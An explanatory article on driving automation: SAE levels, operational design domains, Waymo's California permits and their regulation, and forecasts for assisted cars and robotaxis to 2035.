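# Driver assistance on most roads, driverless cars in limited areas: how driving automation is arriving

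## The levels of driving automation and who does the driving

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle continuously, rather than only stepping in for a moment. In December 2026, two different kinds can share a street. One is a private car that steers itself, keeps its distance from the car in front and slows for bends while its owner sits behind the wheel and watches the road. The other is a robotaxi, a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, whose passenger may be asleep. People call both cars self-driving, but only the private car has a driver on board, because its owner has to notice hazards the software misses, such as a cyclist.

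Engineers, carmakers and regulators distinguish driver assistance from driverless cars with a scale of six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard most people call by its number, J3016. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, is an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. It first issued J3016 in January 2014, largely adopting the levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had used in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and adding a sixth for full automation. The scale reflects this legal origin in that it defines who is supposed to do what, without measuring how well they do it, although SAE International calls its levels technical rather than legal. The standard is voluntary and sets no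 requirements for cars.

The April 2021 edition is still current. The German standards publisher DIN Media listed it as such in its catalogue in August 2026, and *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) takes its definitions from it. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the edition's main changes were a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for people who support a vehicle from a distance. Work began in August 2023 on a successor, a new edition of ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (the matching text that SAE shares with the International Organization for Standardization), but it is still only a draft.

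### The work that the levels divide

SAE International divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, which includes choosing a speed, checking the mirrors and deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making the small, nearly automatic corrections that keep a car in its lane or avoid a sudden obstacle. The *dynamic driving task* includes only the tactical and operational effort, so a robotaxi passenger who types in a destination does none of the driving.

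For assigning levels, the driving task has two main parts. The first is motion control, which means steering, accelerating and braking. The second is watching and responding, which means detecting, recognising and reacting to objects and events.

*Fallback* is a separate job. It begins when the system fails or when the car is about to leave the conditions the system can handle. A person or the system must then either continue driving or bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A system may be able to do the whole driving task in normal operation but not the fallback.

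SAE International's examples show how the job of driving moves from human to machine. At Level 1, when adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set gap to the car ahead) fails, the driver takes back control of the accelerator and brake. At Level 3, when a system that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot get past, it signals the human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human gets ready. At Level 4, when a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, it switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help without anyone in the vehicle having to act.

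The table gives the whole division of labour while the system is switched on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Person in the driver's seat, if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Human | Human | Human | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Driver |
| 2: partial automation | System | Human | Human | Driver |
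| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Human, when asked | On standby |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Passenger |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Passenger |

Some familiar equipment falls outside Levels 1 to 5. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. Old-fashioned cruise control holds a speed without reacting to the car ahead, so a car using it is still at Level 0.

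The largest change in the table for the human comes between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over monitoring the road. A Level 2 system detects enough to follow a lane or a leading car, but there are some events it cannot recognise or respond to, so the driver has to watch for those and handle them.

In March 2025, a man whose tyre had blown stopped at the roadside near Suzhou, China, and walked back about 50 metres to set out a warning triangle. A car with its navigation assistance switched on hit and killed him. The court found that the Level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles on the road, and it convicted the car's driver. The account comes from 经济日报's *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026), a commentary in China's Economic Daily whose title means "Smart assisted driving is not automated driving".

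Levels 3 and 4 differ only in who handles the fallback. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on computer systems that borrows the driving levels as a precedent, places the difference in "fall-back ownership" rather than driving skill. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because they would still need the human on a road without one. Levels 4 and 5 have identical rows in the table, but only Level 4 is limited to an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system.

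### The level belongs to the feature in use

SAE International assigns levels to features rather than to whole vehicles, and a car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use. One car might offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. With all of them off, the car is at Level 0. Phrases such as "a Level 2 car" are therefore nearly always imprecise, but giving the whole vehicle a level causes little confusion for a robotaxi built only for driverless trips, where the feature and the vehicle are effectively the same.

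In a small experiment, drivers switched between Level 0 and Level 1 within a trip, depending on how they judged the traffic. For *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) put 29 people in a driving simulator for six drives of about eight minutes each. Every drive followed the same route through a small town and onto a motorway, and participants could turn adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, on or off as they liked. They kept it on for less of the time when the driving environment was more complex, with denser traffic and, in the hardest version, roadworks. Doing mental arithmetic while driving made no significant difference. Because this was a simulator study of a Level 1 feature, the result may not carry over to systems that also steer.

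Halin and colleagues argue from such shifts that the levels offer drivers little practical help, because drivers need to know who is responsible for what right now. They would prefer an "operational level" that changes as features go on and off. The criticism is fair when applied to a number printed in a sales brochure, because carmakers and buyers have come to treat the level as a fixed property of the car. It applies less to J3016 itself, which already ties the level to whichever features are switched on.

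### A division of roles, not a grade

According to SAE International, the levels are names for different arrangements, not a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. For example, the driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades are at Level 4, but a Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads has a much harder technical job.

An outsider cannot determine a car's level by testing it, because the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do and what it tells the user to do. The level stays the same even if the system or the user performs poorly. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still responsible for being ready to take over. A prototype robotaxi with a test driver at the wheel is still at Level 4, even though the test driver supervises it just as an owner supervises a Level 2 car.

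The same applies to a driver who stops paying attention. In May 2026 a motorist near Huzhou, in eastern China, set the car's cruise assistance to 110 km/h and looked down at a phone. The car struck and killed a passer-by who had just pulled another driver from an overturned van. The motorist was sentenced to one year and nine months in prison, according to 经济日报. The court's view of who was driving matched SAE International's roles, although those roles are not legal findings.

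Because the maker chooses a system's level, two equally capable systems could carry different levels if one company told its customers to keep watching the road and the other told them they could stop. The level partly reflects what a company is prepared to promise, so it is a poor measure of technical progress, and "Level 4" on its own is not evidence that a car is safe. The level is still useful to the person in the car, who needs to know whether they have any role in the driving.

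### Why Level 2 and Level 4 can look alike

Both cars from the opening pull away at the green light, change lanes, brake for a pedestrian and turn left across traffic. If nothing goes wrong, a passenger may find the two rides identical, except that the private car has a person behind the wheel who has not touched the controls.

If the private car had failed to see the pedestrian, its owner was supposed to brake. The robotaxi had no one to do this, so its system had to be good enough on its own. Neither a passenger nor an owner can see this difference from smooth trips, even a hundred of them. A hundred trips without a correction are a good sign about the software, but they do not make the private car Level 4, because its design still relies on a driver to correct it when needed.

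Everyday vocabulary makes the confusion worse. SAE International avoids the word "self-driving" because people use it for a car with no driver present, a car whose user is not driving, and a car whose system does any part of the driving. Both cars on the street are self-driving in the last and broadest sense.

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat may still have a human involved. J3016 distinguishes *remote assistance* from remote driving. Suppose a driverless car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A person in a distant office looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car it may proceed. This is remote assistance, because the person only gives advice and the car still does all the driving, so the car can still be at Level 4. If the design instead relies on the distant person to take the controls when the system cannot cope, even occasionally, the feature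 is at Level 3.

### Today's products and the label "Level 2+"

General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's FSD (Supervised) are all Level 2 systems because the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at once. Super Cruise and BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that the makers have mapped. Tesla's system also handles city streets, including junctions and turns. Audi recently introduced a hands-free Level 2 system, described in Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026), years after giving up on Level 3.

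In China, the largest car market, more than 70% of new passenger cars now have Level 2 systems, according to industry ministry figures cited by *Economic Daily* (经济日报). Level 3 has reached only a few cars, including Mercedes-Benz models with a system certified in 2022. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, is at Level 4, and Božović (2026) also classifies it this way in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. No car on the road is at Level 5.

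Many carmakers describe their more capable Level 2 systems as "Level 2+". Noronha (2026), in *Different levels of ADAS explained*, lists the term among those that confuse car buyers in India ("ADAS" stands for advanced driver assistance systems). Partridge (2026), in *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality*, writes of "L2++". Neither is an official level. SAE International does not allow fractional or qualified levels, such as 2.5 or 2+, because either the human or the system has to watch the road, as the table shows. J3016 does not sort systems by where the driver's hands are, and a driver with their hands in their lap has the same duty to watch as one gripping the wheel.

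The label "Level 2+" meets a real need, because "Level 2" covers both a system that only keeps to its lane on a motorway and one that can take its owner across a city, which are very different purchases. J3016 marks the difference by stating the level together with the conditions, such as Level 2 on motorways or Level 2 on city streets. This gives the buyer the same information without suggesting, as the plus sign does, that the car is partway to Level 3 and the driver partly off duty. 经济日报 complains that some Chinese carmakers openly encourage that reading with slogans promising hands-off driving or whole trips with "zero takeovers".

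SAE International says its level numbers do not imply the order in which the levels will arrive, and carmakers and robotaxi companies have not followed numerical order. Level 2 is common and Level 4 vehicles carry paying passengers, but Level 3 is rare. Which levels will spread from here, on which roads, and in what order?

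## The operational design domain: how a system's limits are defined and enforced

Where a driving automation system can spread depends first on its operational design domain (ODD), or simply its domain. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines this as the conditions in which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and types of road or traffic that must be present or absent. Each feature has its own domain, just as it has its own level, so a car that offers both motorway assistance and automated parking has two domains.

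In September 2026 SAE International replaced the April 2021 edition of J3016. The new edition keeps the six levels but rewords their short descriptions. Level 4 is now described as "automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", and the description of Level 3 also includes the words "under defined conditions". The change is sensible because a company that announces a Level 4 vehicle tells the public very little unless it also names the conditions.

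Some of SAE International's own examples of operational design domains are very narrow. One driverless vehicle works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along one prescribed route. Both vehicles have the same level of automation as a robotaxi that crosses a whole city at night in the rain.

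### What a domain contains

ISO 34503, published in August 2023 as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the international standard for describing a domain. It drew on PAS 1883, a 2020 specification from BSI, the United Kingdom's national standards body. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) turned the British document into a guide to applying ISO 34503.

ISO sorts the attributes of a domain into three groups. The limits in the last column are illustrations.

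| Group | What it covers | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery: things that stay in place | Road type, lanes and markings, signs, surface, junctions, mapped zones, temporary structures such as roadworks | Motorways with clear lane markings |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, snow, wind, temperature, fog and dust, light, data connection | Rain below 2.5 mm an hour |
| Dynamic elements: things that move | Other road users, and the vehicle itself | No pedestrians or cyclists; at most 70 km/h |

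The attributes can depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h on a dry day but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as allowing heavy rain for no more than two minutes.

ISO also specifies that a maker who names a broad category in such a list accepts everything within it. Unqualified "rain" includes a cloudburst, so a maker whose system can handle only light rain must state that limit. Similarly, everything inside a *geofence*, a boundary drawn on a digital map, belongs to the domain unless the maker explicitly excludes it.

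The operational design domain describes the conditions a system is designed to handle, but the streets where a company wants to use it may have other conditions too. ISO calls the conditions on those streets the *target operational domain*. For example, a shuttle built for light rain may serve a town that has thunderstorms. ISO accepts that no practical list can cover everything that happens on a real street, so it asks makers to define the system's limits in objective terms and design it to respond safely when it crosses them.

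### Waymo's domain in California, line by line

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* describes the domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025. On 14 August 2026, the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to carry paying passengers in driverless cars within that domain. The statement covers two vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai. Its headings largely follow California's legal definition of an operational design domain, which includes geography, road type, speed range and environmental conditions.

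| Heading | What Waymo includes | What Waymo excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, other roadways, parking lots and driveways | Nothing that a ride or delivery service could reach |
| Speed | All speed limits | Nothing |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions | Driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours of day and night | Nothing |
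| Geography | One mapped area in Northern California and one in Southern California | Everywhere else |

The weather exclusion covers only snow and ice that have built up on the road, so a flurry that melts on the tarmac is still within the domain. The exclusion also applies only to driverless operation. Waymo gives no measure of "widespread", although ISO would want one. The car is supposed to adapt to rain and fog, and it tends to slow down as either worsens.

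Waymo's statement has no line for roadworks, heavy traffic or a lost data connection. Waymo did not write it in ISO's format, but under ISO's reading rule all of these would be inside the operational design domain. Snow seldom settles on the streets of San Francisco or Los Angeles, so the map is the limit that matters most there.

Waymo also reserves the right to narrow its operations at any time, for some or all of its cars, by hour, weather, road feature or area. It can therefore stop using freeways, as happened in 2026, without changing its approved domain.

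The permit map therefore shows where Waymo may operate. The company's *service area*, where customers can order a ride, is smaller, because Waymo expands in steps and tests and validates its system in each new area before sending cars without drivers there. Someone who lives well inside the approved boundary may find no cars available in the app.

### From the map to a safe stop

Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. In practice this involves several checks, beginning before the car moves.

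The first check uses the map. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial use, requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside the domain it has disclosed. ISO wants manufacturers to test this by trying to switch the system on in a place outside the domain and confirming that it does not engage. The area where the vehicles may drive can also change during the day. Since July 2026, California operators have had to certify that they can act on an emergency geofencing message, which a police or fire official might send to clear the streets around a fire. The operator then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

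During the trip, the system compares the conditions around the car with those its maker specified. In ISO's example of the two speed limits, the software has to detect that rain has begun and lower the limit from 70 to 40 km/h. A dispatcher, a staff member who oversees the vehicles remotely, may do some of this checking. That makes much more sense for a storm that will reach the whole city in an hour than for a flooded dip around the next corner.

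The system then has to determine whether a change amounts to leaving the domain. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines disappear for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its digital map, its other sensors or the vehicle ahead. When they later disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over. SAE International leaves this determination to the system because weather and road markings change too quickly for every lapse to count as an exit. ISO adds that the system should detect that it is approaching the boundary early enough to act.

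When a car is about to leave its operational design domain, the system can switch to a more limited way of driving, such as a lower speed. At Level 3 it can ask the human to drive. At Level 4 it must be able to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition* without help, although a passenger in the driver's seat may sometimes choose to take over. Waymo designs its cars to stop this way whether or not a trained driver is on board. If there is one, the car also alerts the driver, who may continue the trip manually.

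A minimal risk condition has to be stable and stopped, but some stops that meet this definition are much better than others. According to SAE International, the car may stop in its own lane, pull out of traffic first, or drive itself back to its depot. The best choice depends on the fault and the road. If the main power supply fails, a Level 4 system may have to complete the whole manoeuvre on its backup. The car may also keep driving outside its domain for a short time while it looks for somewhere to stop. Otherwise, a car that met settled snow on a bridge would have to stop there.

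A car can need human help while still inside its domain. In another of SAE International's examples, a driverless car comes upon unannounced roadworks within its domain and reports that it cannot get past. A remote assistant sends it a new path around them, and the car drives that path itself.

### At Level 2 the driver guards the limits

Level 2 systems have domains too, but they rely heavily on the supervising driver to notice when the car reaches a limit. If the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, the driver must stop it. Some Level 2 cars brake to a halt by themselves when the driver shows no sign of supervising, which may happen even when the road presents no problem.

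California's deployment rules apply only to Levels 3, 4 and 5, so the maker of a Level 2 system does not have to file a domain or certify that the system will not operate outside it. Some makers build in limits anyway, such as the mapped roads of Super Cruise and BlueCruise, and software can enforce a map boundary fairly easily.

Other limits are harder for the car to recognise. For example, a Level 2 system might lose track of the lane in a sharp bend because it was not built to handle such bends. SAE International does not class this brief lapse as a system failure, since the system is working as designed. The driver may get no warning and has to notice the drift and steer. In the fatal crash near Suzhou, the assistance system could not recognise stationary obstacles, a limit that could not have been shown to the driver on a map.

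This difference explains how Level 2 can work on many more roads than Level 4. A carmaker can offer assistance on a road where the software sometimes makes mistakes because it expects the driver to catch them, whereas a robotaxi company operating there would have to handle them itself. Saying that Level 2 software works on most roads is therefore a weaker claim than saying the same of a driverless car.

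### How a company widens its domain in California

In California, a robotaxi company needs approval from two agencies before it can charge for driverless rides in a new area. The DMV decides whether the cars may drive there. The Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses other passenger carriers, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

The company must first send the DMV an amended application if it wants to add a new area, type of road or vehicle model, change its approved days or hours, remove a restriction such as one on driving in fog, or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. The application fee is $3,275.

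The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 (Insurance Journal, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*, 2026), so Waymo's latest DMV approval came under the previous version. An applicant must now supply an updated *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. For ordinary cars, the applicant must also drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles on public roads across the intended domain. Local authorities receive written notice of the domain, the start date and the hours of operation. The DMV approves the application if the paperwork is complete and it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

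The company then writes to the Commission. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes the procedure and lists Waymo's earlier expansions. After a company's first approval, any change that materially affects its passenger safety plan requires a revised plan. The plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car and reach a human during the trip, and what happens if someone hostile approaches. Commission staff check the revised plan against existing requirements but don't examine the driving again.

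| Area added | DMV approval | Waymo's filing with the Commission | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
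| More of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

The Commission's approval came seven weeks after the DMV's in 2024 and nine weeks after in 2025. The latest expansion took almost nine months, although Waymo waited nearly ten weeks before filing. In May 2026 the Commission's staff also asked for more information about children travelling alone and rider safety during major disruptions.

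Two San Diego bodies protested against that expansion, while 29 organisations and individuals supported it. The Metropolitan Transit System feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. It also wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether driverless services operate there. Its taxi advisory committee warned of job losses. Staff rejected both protests without deciding whether the concerns were justified, saying that the DMV is responsible for road safety and that local control should be addressed in a separate rulemaking.

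The split has a practical drawback. A transit agency's worry about blocked tracks concerned the domain, but the agency took it to the regulator that doesn't judge domains. The DMV must give public notice and wait 30 days before it approves a driverless application, but a city that objects to a wider domain cannot veto it.

The DMV can also shrink a domain. Under the 2026 rules, it may restrict the area, road types, weather or hours, cut the number of cars, or require a person on board. It can impose these limits immediately if it sees an imminent hazard. They are meant for problems that do not warrant suspending or revoking the whole permit.

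### Weak points and remedies

A limit only works if the car can detect when it has reached it. A rainfall limit of 2.5 mm an hour is clear, but a camera records drops and spray, not the hourly rate, and rainfall at a weather station across town may differ from rainfall at the car. Black ice, which the California DMV tells applicants to consider, can look just like a wet road.

The usual remedy is *runtime monitoring*, which means checking continuously that the car is still inside its domain as it drives. ISO asks makers to define each attribute so that the system can determine whether it is still inside, but its standard sets no requirements for the monitoring itself. BSI presents its 2025 guide as an aid to safe monitoring, but a guide does not enable a car to detect ice. A maker can instead choose a cautious substitute that the car measures well, such as air temperature, and exclude every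 freezing night, but it would then lose a good deal of business on freezing nights when the roads are dry.

Monitoring also does little about rare events that happen under permitted conditions. Waymo's statement, for example, does not exclude driving in a city during a power cut. A car there can be on an approved street, in fine weather, at an approved hour, and still face a situation its designers handled badly. If it stops, it may reach a minimal risk condition but block a tram line. When a whole fleet meets the same problem at once, the stopped cars can disrupt a city.

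Test mileage offers limited reassurance because testing can miss rare events. Suppose an awkward event occurs at random, on average once every 100,000 miles. The chance of meeting it at least once in California's minimum of 25,000 test miles is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. For heavy trucks, the minimum for widening a domain is 250,000 miles, which raises the chance to about 92%. Most truck tests of that length would still miss an event ten times rarer. Companies may drive far more than the minimum, and they can also simulate rare events, but only the ones they think of.

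California's other remedies apply after something has gone wrong. Emergency geofencing can keep more cars from arriving, and Waymo told the Commission that it has incident teams and ways of contacting riders during a major disruption. These precautions are useful because a car can be in trouble even inside its domain.

Breadth is a more awkward problem because it is partly the manufacturer's choice. ISO lets the manufacturer set the boundary, and Waymo's stated limits on roads, speed and time exclude almost nothing. A reader can learn the outer limits from them, but not what the cars will do on a foggy evening. In Waymo's defence, a broad domain also commits a company to more. If it says its cars can handle all rain, it cannot later excuse a crash by saying it was raining hard.

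More detailed taxonomies help make such promises testable. The 2025 edition of PAS 1883 adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, along with more examples of how to combine conditions. ASAM, an automotive standards association, is developing OpenODD, a common format for domain descriptions. With these tools, a regulator could ask for "rain up to 10 mm an hour" instead of "all rain" and check the evidence for that figure. But more detail gives the car more conditions to sense, and companies can still choose broad limits.

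A regulator can also impose limits on where a system operates. California bars driverless heavy trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route to a depot or another non-residential facility. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says it wanted to protect places such as residential neighbourhoods and school zones. The DMV had also proposed that truck makers list every route, but dropped this requirement after companies said it would be too burdensome for a growing fleet. It will rely instead on safety cases, regular data reports and its power to demand information about particular incidents. For a domain as wide as Waymo's, these are also more informative than a list of routes, because they deal with how well the cars drive inside the boundary.

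## The case for a lasting mix of supervised assistance and limited driverless service

Several car-market forecasters expect that assisted private cars and robotaxis will continue to coexist. In October 2023, the market-research company S&P Global Mobility predicted that for at least a decade automation would appear mainly in robotaxi fleets in geofenced areas and in private cars with hands-off systems that still require the driver to stay engaged.

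The forecast is almost impossible to get wrong when stated that loosely, because it already describes the streets of 2026. It needs a date and some numbers to be testable. The version below is wrong if any of its four parts is false at the end of 2035.

- Most new cars worldwide have Level 2 as their highest level of automation.
- Driverless miles make up less than a tenth of all miles driven.
- Driverless vehicles still work only inside approved operational design domains.
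- Nobody can buy a car that drives itself wherever a human could, which would be Level 5.

The year 2035 comes from forecasters. S&P Global Mobility expects no Level 5 sales before then, "and probably for some time after that", according to its analyst Jeremy Carlson. Because the forecasters count cars sold rather than miles driven, defining a "small share" as a tenth is a separate judgment, and it makes the forecast easier to meet.

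The part about approved domains is weak. Waymo's filing in California shows that a domain can exclude very little apart from territory, and a company could keep adding territory for years while staying at Level 4. If domains became so wide that few passengers ever reached the edge, driverless service would still be confined to approved domains, but most passengers would not find it limited in practice.

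### Missed promises and early dissenters

The two-track forecast came out of a decade of missed deadlines. In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held its Urban Challenge, in which cars drove themselves through a mock town. Billions of dollars of investment followed. According to S&P Global Mobility, technology firms did most of the early promotion. They treated driving as a problem of sensors and software, which they expected to develop fast, while engineers objected that even limited autonomy was very hard.

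Carlos Ghosn, then the head of Nissan, said that automated cars would be on the road by 2020. The MIT historian of engineering David Mindell recalled in MIT STS's *Jobless Future?* that Elon Musk and others had predicted commuters would be reading or sleeping in the back seat by 2018. According to S&P Global Mobility, excitement about the technology peaked that same year. In 2020, the makers of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, were asking for more time to reach the price and performance that carmakers wanted.

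Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had dissented while the excitement was still growing. In June 2016, he wrote in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* that he expected Level 4 systems to work only in strictly defined settings, such as enclosed garages or dedicated freeway lanes. The South China Morning Post quoted his date of 2075 for cars that could drive in every situation. A fully automated car has to do the right thing whatever happens. A transit planner commenting on the article in Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* stresses that this involves more than technology.

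Shladover was right about the years that followed, though his examples of Level 4 now look too modest. Robotaxis carry passengers through ordinary city traffic, which is much harder than parking in a garage.

In November 2020, the roboticist John Leonard, Mindell and the doctoral student Erik Stayton made a similar forecast in an MIT paper, *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*. They expected cars with no safety driver to need at least a decade to spread over large areas, even where the weather and roads were favourable. Expansion would go region by region, and snowy and rural places would wait longer, according to a summary in ITS Digest's *Widespread Autonomous Driving a Decade Away or More*. Leonard and Mindell wrote from experience, having both helped to develop such technology (Engadget's *Hitting the Books*).

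The region-by-region pattern has held up well, as in Waymo's series of California approvals. The ten-year timeline is harder to judge because it ends in late 2030 and "large areas" has no defined size. One could describe Waymo's current service as covering large areas of California or hardly any of the United States.

*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of deployment timelines which found that none of the earlier predictions for Levels 3 to 5 had come true by September 2022. Companies and investors had tended to predict earlier dates than researchers and public agencies.

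### Why a supervisor opens up more roads

A supervised system can fail often and still be worth buying, because a person catches its mistakes. If a hypothetical system needs human help once every 1,000 miles on average, and the car covers 13,000 miles a year, an attentive driver would step in about 13 times a year, or roughly once a month. Many owners would be happy with that. Without a driver, the same software on the same roads would have about 13 uncaught failures a year. Some would be harmless, such as a drift across an empty lane, but no company could run a taxi service with that failure rate.

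The driver's contribution is easy to underestimate. Suppose the driver catches 99 of every 100 failures. The car then has 0.13 uncaught failures a year, or one in nearly eight years. To match that without a driver, the software could fail only once every 100,000 miles, a hundredfold improvement. In general, if a system fails once every M miles and the driver catches a fraction c of the failures, an uncaught failure occurs once every M/(1 − c) miles.

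An owner can easily overestimate how close a car is to driving itself. If the hypothetical software became 13 times better, its owner would have to step in once a year and might start to think of the car as driverless. But if the same software ran 1,000 robotaxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, it would fail about 3,800 times a year, or more than ten times a day, with no driver to catch the failures.

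A robotaxi company also has to show that failures are rare, which takes many miles of driving. If failures occur at random, a test three times as long as the average distance between them has about a 5% chance of including none. To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail less than once per million miles, a company therefore needs to drive about three million miles without a failure, and more if one occurs.

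Those miles are evidence only about conditions like those in the test. Three million incident-free miles in Phoenix would be poor evidence about Buffalo in January. In a narrow domain, the same junctions, lane markings and weather recur, so the test resembles the service, and the company can exclude whatever its cars handle badly. A carmaker that sells assistance for most roads could never gather such evidence for all of them, so it relies on the driver instead.

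This arithmetic doesn't show that supervised cars are safe, because their safety depends heavily on how well people supervise. If drivers catch 90% of failures rather than 99%, uncaught failures become ten times as common. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the mix will last, because software improves. To support a forecast that it will last until 2035, the forecasters also need an economic argument.

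### Why driverless equipment suits a fleet

Equipment for driverless operation costs more than equipment for driver assistance, but a fleet vehicle can recover that cost over many more hours of use than a private car. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a white paper produced with Boston Consulting Group, puts a Level 2 system at under $700 and a Level 2+ system at up to $3,000. Level 3 systems need similar equipment to Level 4 systems, and both typically cost $7,000 to $10,000.

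Robotaxi operators want their cars on the road for 20 or more hours a day, according to S&P Global Mobility. A robotaxi that works 20 hours a day is in use for 7,300 hours a year, while the private car in the example, at an average of 30 mph, is in use for about 430. Over five years, a $10,000 system costs the private owner about $4.60 per hour of use and the fleet about 27 cents. This overstates the fleet's advantage, because robotaxis spend some of their hours waiting or driving empty and their sensors wear out sooner, but the 17-to-1 difference is large enough that the fleet still pays less per hour of use.

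The fleet also saves a driver's wages, whereas a private owner gains only free time. Carmakers told S&P Global Mobility that too few buyers would pay an extra five-figure sum for Level 4.

Driverless cars also need people to clean and calibrate their sensors and to staff a remote-assistance centre day and night. A fleet operator can maintain the sensors at its own depots and use one centre for hundreds of cars. A private car may sit on the street for a week while dirt collects on its sensors.

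These overheads also help to keep driverless service local. A company needs depots, charging, maps and permits in each new city before it can carry paying riders, so it will start where riders are densely packed. A small town may never offer enough rides to justify a depot. The World Economic Forum expects that the time and investment needed to enter each city will limit supply until at least 2030.

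The fleet-cost argument is weaker for software and remote help, though. Industry leaders surveyed in 2025 for McKinsey's *Where to next?* said that developing the software for urban robotaxis takes more than $3 billion. A carmaker with millions of customers could spread that cost over far more cars than a robotaxi company with a few thousand. It could also handle its customers' calls for help in one centre, as breakdown services do. The fleet's remaining advantage is mostly in hardware and its maintenance, and hardware gets cheaper over time.

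### What the forecasters expect by 2035

The World Economic Forum expects 38% of new cars worldwide in 2035 to have Level 2 and 21% to have Level 2+. Only about 4% would have any Level 4 capability, and some of those could use it only on highways. About a third would still be at Level 0 or Level 1. Level 0 would still dominate in India, so "assistance on most roads" is mainly a forecast for China and richer countries. The Forum based its forecast on consumer trust, prices and what buyers will pay, technical obstacles, regulation, and the readiness of related businesses such as insurers and fleet managers.

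The white paper forecasts large robotaxi fleets in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, up from six in 2024, with most of them in China and the United States.

S&P Global Mobility built its 2023 forecast from individual car models, using manufacturers' plans, regulations, costs and interviews across the supply chain. In the headline figures, published that September, Level 2+ and Level 3 vehicles together reach at least 31% of sales in 2035. Vehicles with any Level 4 function stay below 6%, and in the early privately owned ones that function is mostly self-parking.

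Counterpoint Research's *Global ADAS Penetration to Reach 94% by 2035* (2026) is more recent and forecasts that Level 2 systems will have 65% of the market in 2035. That figure includes Level 2+, according to a separate Counterpoint summary. A month later, Counterpoint's *Global Robotaxi L4 Vehicle Sales Market to Reach $54 Billion by 2035* (2026) forecast robotaxi sales using a model of fleet growth, usage and costs.

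| Worldwide forecast for 2035 | Level 2 and Level 2+ | Any Level 4 | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global Mobility, 2023 | At least 31% for Levels 2+ and 3 combined | Under 6% | Fewer than 800,000 sold that year |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | 59% | About 4% | Large fleets in 40 to 80 cities |
| Counterpoint Research, 2026 | About 65% | No figure | 1.3 million sold that year |

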